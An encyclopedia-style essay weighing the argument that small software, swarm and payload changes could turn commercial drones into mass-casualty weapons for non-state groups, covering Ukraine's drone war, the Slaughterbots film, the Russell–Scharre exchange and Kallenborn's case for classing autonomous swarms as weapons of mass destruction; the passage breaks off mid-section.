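# Autonomous armed drones, added payloads and the risk of spread to non-state groups

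## What autonomous armed drones are, and the argument about small changes

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. Most have a human pilot who flies them remotely, using a camera. Once a person activates an autonomous armed drone, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Remotely piloted drones have fired missiles in war since 2001. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, much smaller and cheaper models have become one of the main weapons in the war there. Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that both sides now use drones with artificial intelligence (AI). Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, has warned that by 2027 AI might be taking the lead in combat decisions.

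Some researchers and arms control organisations argue that the small drones now on sale would need only a few modest changes to become weapons of mass killing, and that terrorists could make those changes themselves. Such changes, or augmentations, might affect a drone's software, the number of drones in an attack, or the payload, which is whatever a drone carries, from a camera to a weapon. Chemical and biological payloads cause the most alarm.

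### Kinds of armed drone

The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, uses it for both the tiny aircraft that soldiers use to scout buildings and large ones armed with many missiles and bombs. The large ones are remotely piloted aircraft in the older sense. A crew on the ground flies them and fires their weapons over a radio or satellite link. These aircraft are expensive and usually need a runway, and most belong to governments.

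A long-range one-way attack drone flies, often for hundreds of kilometres, to a place that someone chose before launch, and explodes there.

First-person-view (FPV) drones are much smaller and far more numerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone glossary* (2025) describes them as small, fairly cheap machines that send live video to the operator, who flies as if looking out from the drone. Hobbyists flew them before soldiers did. Many FPV drones carry explosives and crash into their targets, so they are also one-way attack drones.

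Most of the argument concerns FPV drones, because of their price and how quickly production has grown. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, puts Ukraine's output in 2022 at about 5,000 drones from seven companies. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, and Ukrainian forces were using over 200,000 drones a month.

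### One flight under three degrees of control

In an ordinary remote-controlled attack on a supply truck a few kilometres behind the front line, a pilot wearing video goggles launches an FPV drone, follows a road until the truck comes into view, and steers the drone into it. The pilot controls the drone until impact. According to Breaking Defense (2025), such a flight can fail because the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained, or because enemy jamming breaks the radio signal, and the drone crashes in the countryside.

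In a semi-autonomous drone, the pilot still finds the target and selects it on the screen, but software steers the final approach, typically the last kilometre or less. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose terms are used in much of the debate, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Tracking and homing can be automatic. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, in which operators chose the targets on their screens and onboard software could adjust a drone's course if the radio link failed.

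In the autonomous version, a person sends the drone towards the road and activates it. Software then chooses the target by comparing the camera's images with a general description of a military truck, and the drone attacks whatever fits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls such a description a "target profile". The central objection in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is that, because the weapon relies on a profile, the person who activates it cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. For example, the drone may attack a farmer whose lorry matches the profile.

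The classes differ by who chooses the target, regardless of whether the drone flies itself. A long-range drone that flies for hours without a pilot is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose the building it attacks. The ICRC's definition therefore excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target already chosen. It doesn't require AI, so it includes some very crude devices, such as landmines, which explode when someone steps on them. (The US directive does not cover mines.) Autonomous weapons in the air are not new. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them.

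A weapon can also be autonomous while a person watches it. The Department of Defense calls autonomous weapons "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop them during an attack. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in military use are supervised in this way. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars or warships, mostly in places without civilians, and many are fixed in position. A small drone that hunted people on its own would differ in all these respects.

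The same drone could belong to either class, depending on its settings and its users' orders. By some accounts, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but Just Security recounts that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. This helps the argument about small changes, because it suggests that the last step to autonomy may be to lift a restriction. But the restriction exists partly for practical reasons, since autonomous weapons can hit the wrong things and an adversary can hack them. A group that does not mind killing bystanders has less reason to keep it. The American definitions may soon change, since a White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

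It is hard to establish how much autonomy is in use. Ukraine has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, and *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the country's military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. At that stage, AI assisted with single functions such as recognising a target or steering the final approach. Of the nearly two million drones Kyiv ordered in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to figures Breaking Defense took from a report by the analyst Kateryna Bondar.

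Those numbers are old, and there are now reports of more. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said that ten drones found and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed this, and officially Ukraine fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person. Both reports are weak evidence without corroboration, since the first comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Russia and the second from someone in the drone industry.

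### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument about small changes runs as follows.

1. Small drones are cheap and dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses.
2. Autonomy removes the need for one pilot per drone, so a few people could launch a great many.
3. Payloads are interchangeable. An aircraft that can lift a camera can lift something harmful of the same weight.
4. Small changes to existing drones would therefore make them far more lethal, and non-state groups could carry them out.

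In this debate, a non-state group is an armed, criminal or terrorist organisation, or an individual, that does not act as part of a government. Different writers emphasise different steps of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped make the short film *Slaughterbots*, has stressed the second step. So have those who want the law to treat large drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, a term that conventionally means nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

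The *Fact Sheet* (2023) from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy organisation, gives a short version of the argument that includes the payload step. The Center argues that autonomous weapons cost less than other advanced means of delivery, need little training or dedicated staff, and come in large numbers. It expects commercial sales to make terrorists and lone attackers more able to use them. It concludes that chemical or biological attack becomes a pressing worry because of "how much better suited for delivery drones are as opposed to missiles".

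The fact sheet moves quickly between drones and autonomous weapons. Its only battlefield example is Ukrainian drones dropping grenades on Russian tanks, and a human ordinarily pilots such drones. The example supports the premise about cost but is not evidence about autonomy. The wider argument has the same weakness, because its conclusion contains three claims and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

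### The claim about software and numbers

This claim is that better software and larger numbers make drones much deadlier even if they carry nothing new. There is a good deal of evidence on this from Ukraine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reported that AI had raised the share of FPV strikes that hit from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Most of that gain came from semi-autonomy, with a pilot still choosing the target. Each drone therefore became more effective, but we can't tell from this whether one person could now do the work of fifty.

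Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine about tripled in the eighteen months to July 2026. UN Geneva (2025) reported that 139 civilians were killed and 738 injured in January 2025, with short-range drones responsible for almost 30 per cent of these casualties. In July 2026 short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710, the most in any month of the full-scale war, according to UN figures in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. UN Ukraine reports that people displaced from the front line told UN monitors they had felt hunted while shopping or walking their dogs.

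So cheap drones with ordinary explosives can kill many civilians. But the July toll comes from a month of separate attacks in a war between two states with large drone industries. Many such attacks involve FPV drones, whose cameras show the operator the target. Ukraine achieved its own numbers by training people. Molloy describes new military specialities for drone operators and a new branch of the armed forces. All of this could have happened even if the second premise were false.

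Direct evidence for that premise would be a case in which a few people launched many drones that chose their own targets and hit them reliably. Many drones flown at once might be enough, even if they did not share information and coordinate their actions as a drone swarm does. The closest case is the reported Ukrainian test, if it happened, which involved ten drones and the resources of an army at war. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer of drone software, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but he considered mass deployment a much harder problem.

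### The claim about payloads

The third premise is plainly right for conventional explosives. Soldiers in Ukraine have been hanging grenades on camera drones for years. A grenade is a finished weapon with a well-known effect, so an attacker who has one needs little more than an aircraft to carry it to the right place.

The argument is weakest for chemical and biological agents, because a drone that can carry an agent cannot necessarily cause mass casualties with it. Somebody must first obtain a dangerous agent, the attack must expose many people to it, and doctors and public authorities must fail to limit the harm. The drone provides only the transport. If lack of transport was what held earlier attackers back, cheap drones greatly increase the risk. If they failed for other reasons, a better vehicle would have made little difference. Only the history of their attempts can show which it was.

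The category is also wide. It includes drones that drop tear gas, a chemical agent that causes temporary irritation, so an accurate report of "chemical drones" may describe nothing close to a weapon of mass killing.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that drones suit these agents better than missiles do. It gives no case in support, and its conclusion does not claim that such an attack would cause mass casualties. Drones could be better than missiles for this purpose and still work badly. The comparison is also more relevant to what a government might gain than to terrorism, since most non-state groups have no missiles to replace.

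### The claim about who could obtain the result

Almost anyone can obtain the basic aircraft. An expert witness told the UK Parliament that most of the small drones flying in Ukraine, including FPV models, are civilian products and "basically always Chinese". Proliferation, the spread of a weapon or of the ability to make it, has also been fast among governments. Molloy reports that three countries had armed drones in 2010, more than 40 had them in 2024, and 118 have them now. The jump from 40 to 118 in two years probably reflects different ways of counting, but the number has clearly risen.

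These figures count states, and drones in general. They don't show whether non-state groups can get the augmented version, which the argument depends on. Software is the most likely route, because it costs almost nothing to copy. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous targeting can arrive as an update and spread rapidly across military units, and a group that got a working copy might benefit in the same way. Large numbers of drones are harder to get. Ukraine's millions of drones depend on hundreds of companies and foreign money, and a group that has to buy in secret has neither. A biological or chemical payload would be a separate problem, which the sale of cheap drones does not solve.

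## The Slaughterbots film and the dispute over its warning

*Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute fictional film released in November 2017, introduced a mass audience to the idea that a few people could launch a great many drones, because no drone would need its own pilot. Crowder (2017), who interviewed Stuart Russell for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls him the prime mover behind the film. Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with writers and filmmakers at the effects company Space Digital. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for the film.

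### What the film shows and why Russell made it

The film has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company shows a live audience his new product, a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills without a pilot. In the other, drones like it kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries, and nobody knows who sent them. Russell then appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists.

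According to Kumar (2017), in *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*, Russell presented the film in Geneva at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, hosted the event. So the first audience was mostly diplomats, and the film was meant to change their minds about a treaty.

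Russell explained his reasons in a 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He had joined the campaign in 2013, when Human Rights Watch wrote to him about robots that might mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. He came to think that this focus on mistakes was a strategic error, because a weapon that never misidentified anyone would still let its owner kill on a huge scale. When he addressed the CCW in 2015, he therefore appealed to national self-interest, arguing that autonomous weapons would become cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that this made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British.

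An open letter followed that summer, signed by 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people, but it did not bring a treaty. Russell also found that journalists kept illustrating the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films, which made the weapons look like science fiction and suggested that the danger was a machine that comes to hate humans. He wanted to replace those pictures, and he reports with some satisfaction that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually took their place.

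Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the film's sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing weapons that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The film had more than two million views by late December 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) puts the later total at over 70 million.

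The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the film "sensationalist" in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, and noted that the campaign had even built a website for the fictional arms company. Two academics disagreed about the film in The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*. One thought that over-dramatic films might cause panic and that existing law was the right framework for military uses. The other, Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who belonged to a campaign for robot arms control, welcomed the film as a wake-up call. These disagreements are mostly about tone and don't settle whether the film's forecast is sound.

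### Russell's case in 2022

Russell made the argument about non-state groups most clearly in a World Economic Forum article, *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. He noted that armed groups could already fly home-made drones by remote control or send them to a fixed location, and that civilian drones could already find their way through dense obstacles and follow a particular person. He concluded that groups would be able to convert civilian drones into autonomous weapons.

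Russell argues that once someone has adapted the software for killing, it will spread around the world, and that there is "no practical way to prevent the spread of this code". Unlike uranium, which a government can lock up and count, code can't be recalled, so controls have to apply to the aircraft themselves.

He sees no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons at home, but he thinks these would differ little from small numbers of piloted ones, except perhaps in assassinations, where an attacker would be harder to trace. He worries instead about large numbers, because a small terrorist group has few pilots and can use only a few piloted drones, and autonomous drones remove that limit.

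He therefore recommends that states agree on anti-proliferation measures that bind the makers and buyers of civilian drones, just as existing rules stop people from diverting nuclear material and industrial chemicals into weapons. He also recommends a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because controls on civilian drones would be pointless if a group could buy the finished weapon from an arms manufacturer. He gives the example of the Kargu, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, and says it had already reached non-state groups in Libya.

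The warning's weak point is scale, because free software can make every drone that a group owns autonomous but doesn't give the group any more drones. Russell knows this, which is why he wants to control hardware. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he said that people could already build a working prototype and that the barrier was mass production. In 2022 he proposed, among other things, that intelligence services look for anyone who buys parts in bulk or sets up an assembly line. That makes sense only if such preparations are fairly visible, and if they are, a terrorist group would find it hard to reach the scale he fears, at least in a country whose government is looking.

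### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

Within weeks of the film's release, Paul Scharre criticized it in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had led the working group behind the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons before moving to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. He thought the film worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

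Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes Scharre, who agreed that the technology exists but objected to four other assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful" and argued that a treaty would not solve the problem.

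Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. They mainly defended the claim that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, which they said they and many other experts still found plausible. Scharre ended the exchange in February. In an extract published by CNAS (2018), he remarked that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about what will come of it, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. This describes the dispute fairly and explains why nobody could settle it in 2018. Several of the points can now be checked against nine years of events.

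### Mass production by governments

Scharre's doubts that governments would make small lethal drones in bulk look mistaken today, at least on quantity. Ukraine alone was making millions of FPV drones a year by 2025. Probably few people on either side of the argument expected a country at war to build an industry of that size so quickly.

But he also said the film assumed that governments would produce the drones to use them *as weapons of mass destruction*. The drones in Ukraine are used for ordinary war. They attack vehicles, positions, individual soldiers and, too often, civilians, one at a time and mostly with a person choosing the target. They are also bigger than the palm-sized machine in the film. There is no good evidence that any government has stockpiled small autonomous drones to kill a population.

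Russell's argument does not really depend on a government having that intention. In 2019 he told Breaking Defense that legal mass production could make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles. An army that buys millions of drones for ordinary purposes still creates the factories, the supply of parts and the stockpiles. The evidence on this point now supports him more than it did. It is still uncertain how easily anyone could turn a stock of piloted drones into autonomous ones. Russell saw this as a danger, and in 2022 he asked that manufacturers design remotely piloted weapons so that a software change could not make them autonomous.

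### Defences

In the film nothing can stop the drones, and Scharre called this helplessness a "farce". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones. He said something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. In 2019 he added that a growing threat gives more people a reason to invest in protection. Russell did not accept that defences would keep pace, and wrote in 2022 that autonomous weapons could evade or destroy defensive systems.

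Scharre was right that defences would appear and that many would work. In Ukraine, at least half of the FPV strikes without AI missed, partly because of jamming. But AI raised the hit rate there, which is evidence for Russell's view, since software has already offset some of that protection. The contest between drones and defences remains undecided and may never settle, because each side in the war keeps adapting to the other.

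Scharre's reasoning seems weaker for civilians than for armies. A military base can have guards, jammers and nets because someone has chosen to protect it and paid to do so. People on their way to the shops usually have none of these. Ukraine's record civilian toll from short-range drones in July 2026 came after more than four years in which both sides had strong incentives to develop countermeasures. The toll doesn't show that the drones are unstoppable, but it suggests that countermeasures can exist without being available to civilians.

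But all this evidence comes from separate attacks, and the film was about large numbers of drones arriving together. The casualty figures don't show how defences would cope with that.

### Terrorists and large numbers

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre wrote in 2017 that nothing could keep the underlying technology from would-be terrorists, and compared it with the cars that some of them drive into crowds. He said crude home-made autonomous weapons were coming, whatever governments did. Russell said almost the same in 2022. They disagree about whether a group could ever go from a few such weapons to thousands.

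Scharre disagreed with the film's warning, arguing that governments can keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands and that terrorists cannot carry out very large coordinated attacks. Russell and his colleagues reply to the second point that autonomy changes what coordination requires, because software replaces pilots whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit, train and conceal. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further. He told The Next Web (2021) that drug cartels would prefer such weapons if they cost no more than an AK-47, because the killers would no longer get caught. He also expected most of the weapons to be used by civilians against civilians.

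This answer is right that pilots are a real constraint, as Ukraine's effort to train them shows. But a group would also have to buy, arm, store, move and launch the aircraft without anyone noticing, and autonomous flight helps with none of that. The reply is therefore strongest against the claim that only a shortage of pilots holds terrorists back, which Scharre never made.

In his point about military-grade weapons, he assumed, as the film did, that dangerous drones would start in government arsenals and leak out. In Ukraine, drones have mostly moved the other way, with soldiers adopting civilian products. Securing arsenals matters less when shops sell much the same aircraft that armies use. Russell's shift in 2022 towards civilian drones fits what happened better than the film did.

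Scharre also made a testable forecast in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He listed attacks from the previous few weeks, including those by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and by three remote-controlled boats on a tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that non-state groups would carry out more attacks of this kind, on a larger scale and with greater autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. He thought it unlikely that these attacks would reach a scale that could reasonably be described as mass destruction.

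So far this has held up fairly well. Armed groups have kept using drones, but the mass killing has not happened. The millions of drones belong to states, and even the unconfirmed Ukrainian test of autonomous drones was small and backed by an army. Tegmark's prediction has held up less well to date. Drones do kill many civilians, but soldiers cause most of those deaths, and the cheap drones involved usually have a pilot. Prices fell as he and Russell expected, but for piloted drones rather than the autonomous ones they feared most.

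The absence of a catastrophe in the nine years since the film is only limited evidence against its warning. Nine years is a short time for a new weapon, and for most of that time groups could not simply download good autonomous targeting software. If a working copy began to circulate, past restraint would be a poor guide to what groups would do.

### What a treaty could do

Scharre's last objection was to the proposed ban, which he wrote would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons themselves. He added that it might not even cover the drones in the film, which are "actually fairly discriminate". They can recognise an individual face, so a rule against weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians would do little to restrict them.

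Russell and his co-authors answered that Scharre's view that bans are ineffective or counterproductive was inconsistent with the historical record. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell names the ban on biological weapons as the precedent he finds most persuasive. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Richard Nixon became convinced that such weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hopes the major powers will reason the same way about autonomous weapons, since a cheap weapon of mass destruction helps weak attackers more than strong states.

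The precedent shows that a powerful state can give up a type of weapon out of self-interest. It is harder to apply to drones because an army that depends on them as heavily as Ukraine's will not easily accept limits on improving them.

The two sides were partly addressing different questions about terrorists. Russell told Breaking Defense that no spy agency or monitoring body could stop everyone who wanted to make a few drones. A ban would instead prevent countries and companies from producing swarms openly, and inspectors could look for secret factories, perhaps on the model of the body that polices the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scharre's objection is correct about home-made weapons, but it does not count against using a treaty to prevent open mass production.

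The harder problem for Russell's plan has emerged since, because the factories now exist and legally make drones for human pilots. If a forbidden drone differs from a permitted one mainly in its software, inspectors will not find the difference by counting aircraft.

A narrower ban would avoid some of this difficulty. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only autonomous weapons below a certain size. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small exploding projectiles. Such a rule would cover the drones in the film however well they chose their victims, which answers Scharre's point about discrimination. It would also let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought the proposal was better than nothing, but he feared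 that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would constantly push against the size limit, and that a black market would develop.

This objection is the hardest to check because it concerns what would happen under a treaty that did not exist in 2018. Some historical examples are encouraging and others are discouraging.

### Timing, and what the authors have said since

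Forecasts of when such weapons would arrive varied widely. Russell recalls that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners estimated 20 to 30 years, and the Russian ambassador gave a similar figure two years later. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The long forecasts now look badly wrong. Several reports describe small drones that attacked people autonomously, and an autonomous drone may have been responsible for a killing in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. If even one of these accounts is true, such weapons arrived many years earlier than the ambassador predicted.

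The short forecast is harder to judge because the roboticists were talking about what someone could build. They may well have been right about a prototype, but the film shows large numbers of miniature drones working together and reliably finding their victims. There is no sound public evidence that anyone has done this.

Russell's language has become firmer. In January 2018 he and his co-authors called it "plausible" that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. By June 2021, in a Spectrum article that Futurism quotes, he, Aguirre, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky wrote that they would "inevitably" do so, because weapons without human supervision can be deployed in vast numbers. The evidence does not support "inevitably", because money, supply and the need for secrecy still limit numbers even when supervision does not.

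CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre, lists a June article whose title announces that lethal autonomous weapons exist and an August article in the Financial Times whose title calls for a ban "before they become a threat". Russell's distinction between a prototype and mass production reconciles the two titles.

Scharre still doubts that a general ban is possible. According to Rodriguez, who later interviewed him for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he thinks the military incentives are too strong, but he does favour specific limits. In the interview, Scharre described a "flash war", in which opposing military systems react to each other so fast that fighting escalates before people can intervene. He compared this to sudden crashes on automated stock markets. This concern is about states rather than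 terrorists with tiny drones. Tegmark still wants firm legal prohibitions. In a February 2026 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to the issue of autonomous weapons*, he called on lawmakers to write "red lines" into law, so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy.

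## The proposal to class autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell's warning that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction (WMD) was about how many people they could kill. But the term also appears in treaties and criminal law. Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and terrorism, examined whether it should also cover drone swarms in law in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre. The study starts from *Slaughterbots* and concludes that drone swarms in general are not WMD, but that one kind is.

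### Which swarms Kallenborn means

Kallenborn uses "drone swarm" only for machines that communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another, including vehicles on land and at sea. If people coordinate all the drones, either live or through a program written beforehand, he calls them "drones en masse". The thousand or so drones that formed the Olympic rings in the sky in 2018 followed a program and did not communicate, so they were drones en masse even though they looked like a swarm. The 13 home-made drones that attacked Russian forces in Syria that January were also drones en masse.

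His proposal covers only armed, fully autonomous swarms, meaning those that move and choose targets by themselves. He considers a swarm morally no different from any other long-range munition if a person chooses its targets.

This excludes the best-known military example. In a later handbook chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn names Israel as the first state to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) reports that those drones located Hamas militants and that ground-based missiles carried out the attacks.

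In 2020 Kallenborn found no case of a true swarm being used in an attack, and he knew of no non-state group that had developed one. Anyone can fly many shop-bought drones at once, he wrote, but making them communicate and adapt is a significant technical challenge, particularly for non-state groups. He expected only states with advanced armed forces to succeed in the near term, but thought non-state groups might build basic swarms later. So the proposal was mostly about preventing future weapons, initially those of governments.

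### How the UN and US law define the term

The UN's definition of WMD dates from 1948 and came from its Commission for Conventional Armaments. According to Time's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, suggested including anything able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake, which would have defined WMD purely by effect. The commission instead listed atomic weapons, radioactive material weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

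Kallenborn finds this wording useless because chemical and biological weapons vary so much in their effects. An assassin used a poisoned pellet to kill one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov. If a weapon only had to match that to count as a weapon of mass destruction, everything from a handgun to a tank would qualify. This reading is ungenerous, since the commission was presumably thinking of what chemical and biological weapons can do in war.

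A broader reading of the UN's definition might already cover a large enough swarm. Viveros Álvarez, a Mexican lawyer who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, writes that a swarm becomes a WMD once it is large enough to match the destructive capability of the listed weapons, whatever munitions it carries.

American law has no single definition of a weapon of mass destruction. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) found at least four in federal statutes. Some list types of weapon, while others require the capability or intention to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", which Congress never quantified. The criminal statute, the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons and any "destructive device", which includes bombs and grenades. It sets no minimum level of harm.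 Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing, and courts have applied it to people with pipe bombs.

A terrorist who attacked people in the United States with one remotely piloted drone and one grenade could therefore already face a WMD charge, with a sentence of up to life in prison, or the death penalty if anyone was killed. Kallenborn's proposal would change little for American prosecutors. The statute also applies the term to weapons, such as a single grenade, that cannot cause mass destruction.

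### Harm that grows with numbers

Kallenborn found no clear answer in the definitions, so he looked at why governments treat WMD separately. He identified three reasons: WMD can do far more harm than other weapons, they raise moral objections because they kill civilians and soldiers alike, and they injure people in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation, which call for special defences. He conceded that the third reason does not apply to swarms, since an explosive on a drone injures people as any explosive does, and based his case on the scale of harm and the danger to civilians.

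The argument about scale is that someone could in principle build a swarm big enough to exceed any casualty threshold a government sets for mass destruction. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn illustrated this with displays by the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

The displays are weaker evidence than they seem. Intel also flew the Olympic drones, which Kallenborn himself says were not a swarm because they did not communicate. According to his study, the main limit on a swarm's size is the flow of information between a growing number of drones, a problem that a preprogrammed light show avoids. According to the later handbook chapter, swarms also need a strong industrial base, which is a severe limit for a terrorist group.

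Kallenborn accepts that the harm would depend on a swarm's size, its weapons and the defences it met. An autonomous swarm with a single armed drone would technically fit his category without threatening many people. He therefore wants states to agree on a threshold, perhaps using a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the size of their munitions. In his essay *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020), published two months later, he admits that if a treaty restricted swarms of more than 1,000 drones, an adversary might build one with 999. He thinks such a limit would still be useful, because armies would no longer have to plan for swarms of 10,000.

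Kallenborn also raises the possibility of swarms that carry chemical or biological weapons.

### Whether a swarm can tell civilians from combatants

In Kallenborn's argument about civilians, larger swarms create pressure to let the drones choose targets themselves, because one person can't follow what every drone is doing and adding operators cancels much of the saving in cost. The drones' software would then have to distinguish a rake from a rifle, perhaps in rain or shadow. Even if it recognises the rifle, the person holding it may be a farmer, or a soldier who is too ill or badly wounded to fight and so is not a lawful target. One drone's mistake can also spread to the whole swarm, for example if it identifies a line of civilian vehicles as a military convoy.

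Kallenborn acknowledges that the technical limits behind much of his case may change. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he calls autonomous swarms "inherently" unable to tell civilian from military targets. But in the study he writes that they will be indiscriminate "in the near term" and that future technology might solve the problem.

The study quotes two roboticists who disagree about this. In 2012 Noel Sharkey expected robots to manage, at most, limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually do better than soldiers, partly because a robot is expendable and so can hold its fire. Sharkey's timescale already looks too long, since software in Ukraine can recognise some military targets. But recognising a truck is much easier than judging whether a wounded man is still fighting, and there is no good evidence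 that any weapon can make that judgement reliably.

If the software did improve enough, an autonomous swarm would stop being a WMD by Kallenborn's criteria, although it could kill as many people as before. No other weapon in the category would lose its status this way. A biological weapon, for example, remains a WMD when its guidance system improves. Kallenborn even recommends that governments develop software to check whether a target is civilian, while warning that this could encourage proliferation by weakening moral opposition.

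The danger to civilians also depends on where people use the weapon. Kallenborn notes that warships are easier to recognise than soldiers, and that an automated gun in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is unlikely to encounter a civilian. But a swarm, he argues, can move. A gun turret on the Antarctic ice threatens almost nobody, but with wheels it could reach a research station. This is a fair reason to worry about mobile weapons, though the risk then depends on how well their owners can confine them.

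Viveros Álvarez bases the argument on the limits of human attention, which will probably last longer than the limits of image recognition. She says that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands of drones, and that such a swarm is therefore inherently indiscriminate. But even if no one can supervise every drone, whether the drones choose targets badly still depends on their software. She also predicts that such swarms would never pass the legal review required for new weapons because AI is unreliable, but "never" is hard to justify when the technology is changing this fast.

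The test has a different weakness when applied to terrorism. A group that wants to kill civilians does not need a weapon that mistakes them for soldiers, and accurate recognition would help the group find its targets. Scharre had already said that the drones in *Slaughterbots* are fairly discriminate, so the weapons that prompted Kallenborn's study might not count as WMD under Kallenborn's own test.

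### Rifles, landmines and cluster munitions

Both arguments should also give sensible results for weapons that nobody normally calls WMD.

Rifles meet the condition about scale, because enough of them could exceed any threshold. Del Terzo and Dunne make a similar point about handguns, which contribute to tens of thousands of homicides a year without counting as WMD. But a rifle fires where a person aims it, so it does not meet the condition about civilians, and Kallenborn requires both. Rifles therefore don't refute his proposal, but they do show that being able to add more of a weapon is, by itself, weak evidence that the weapon is a WMD.

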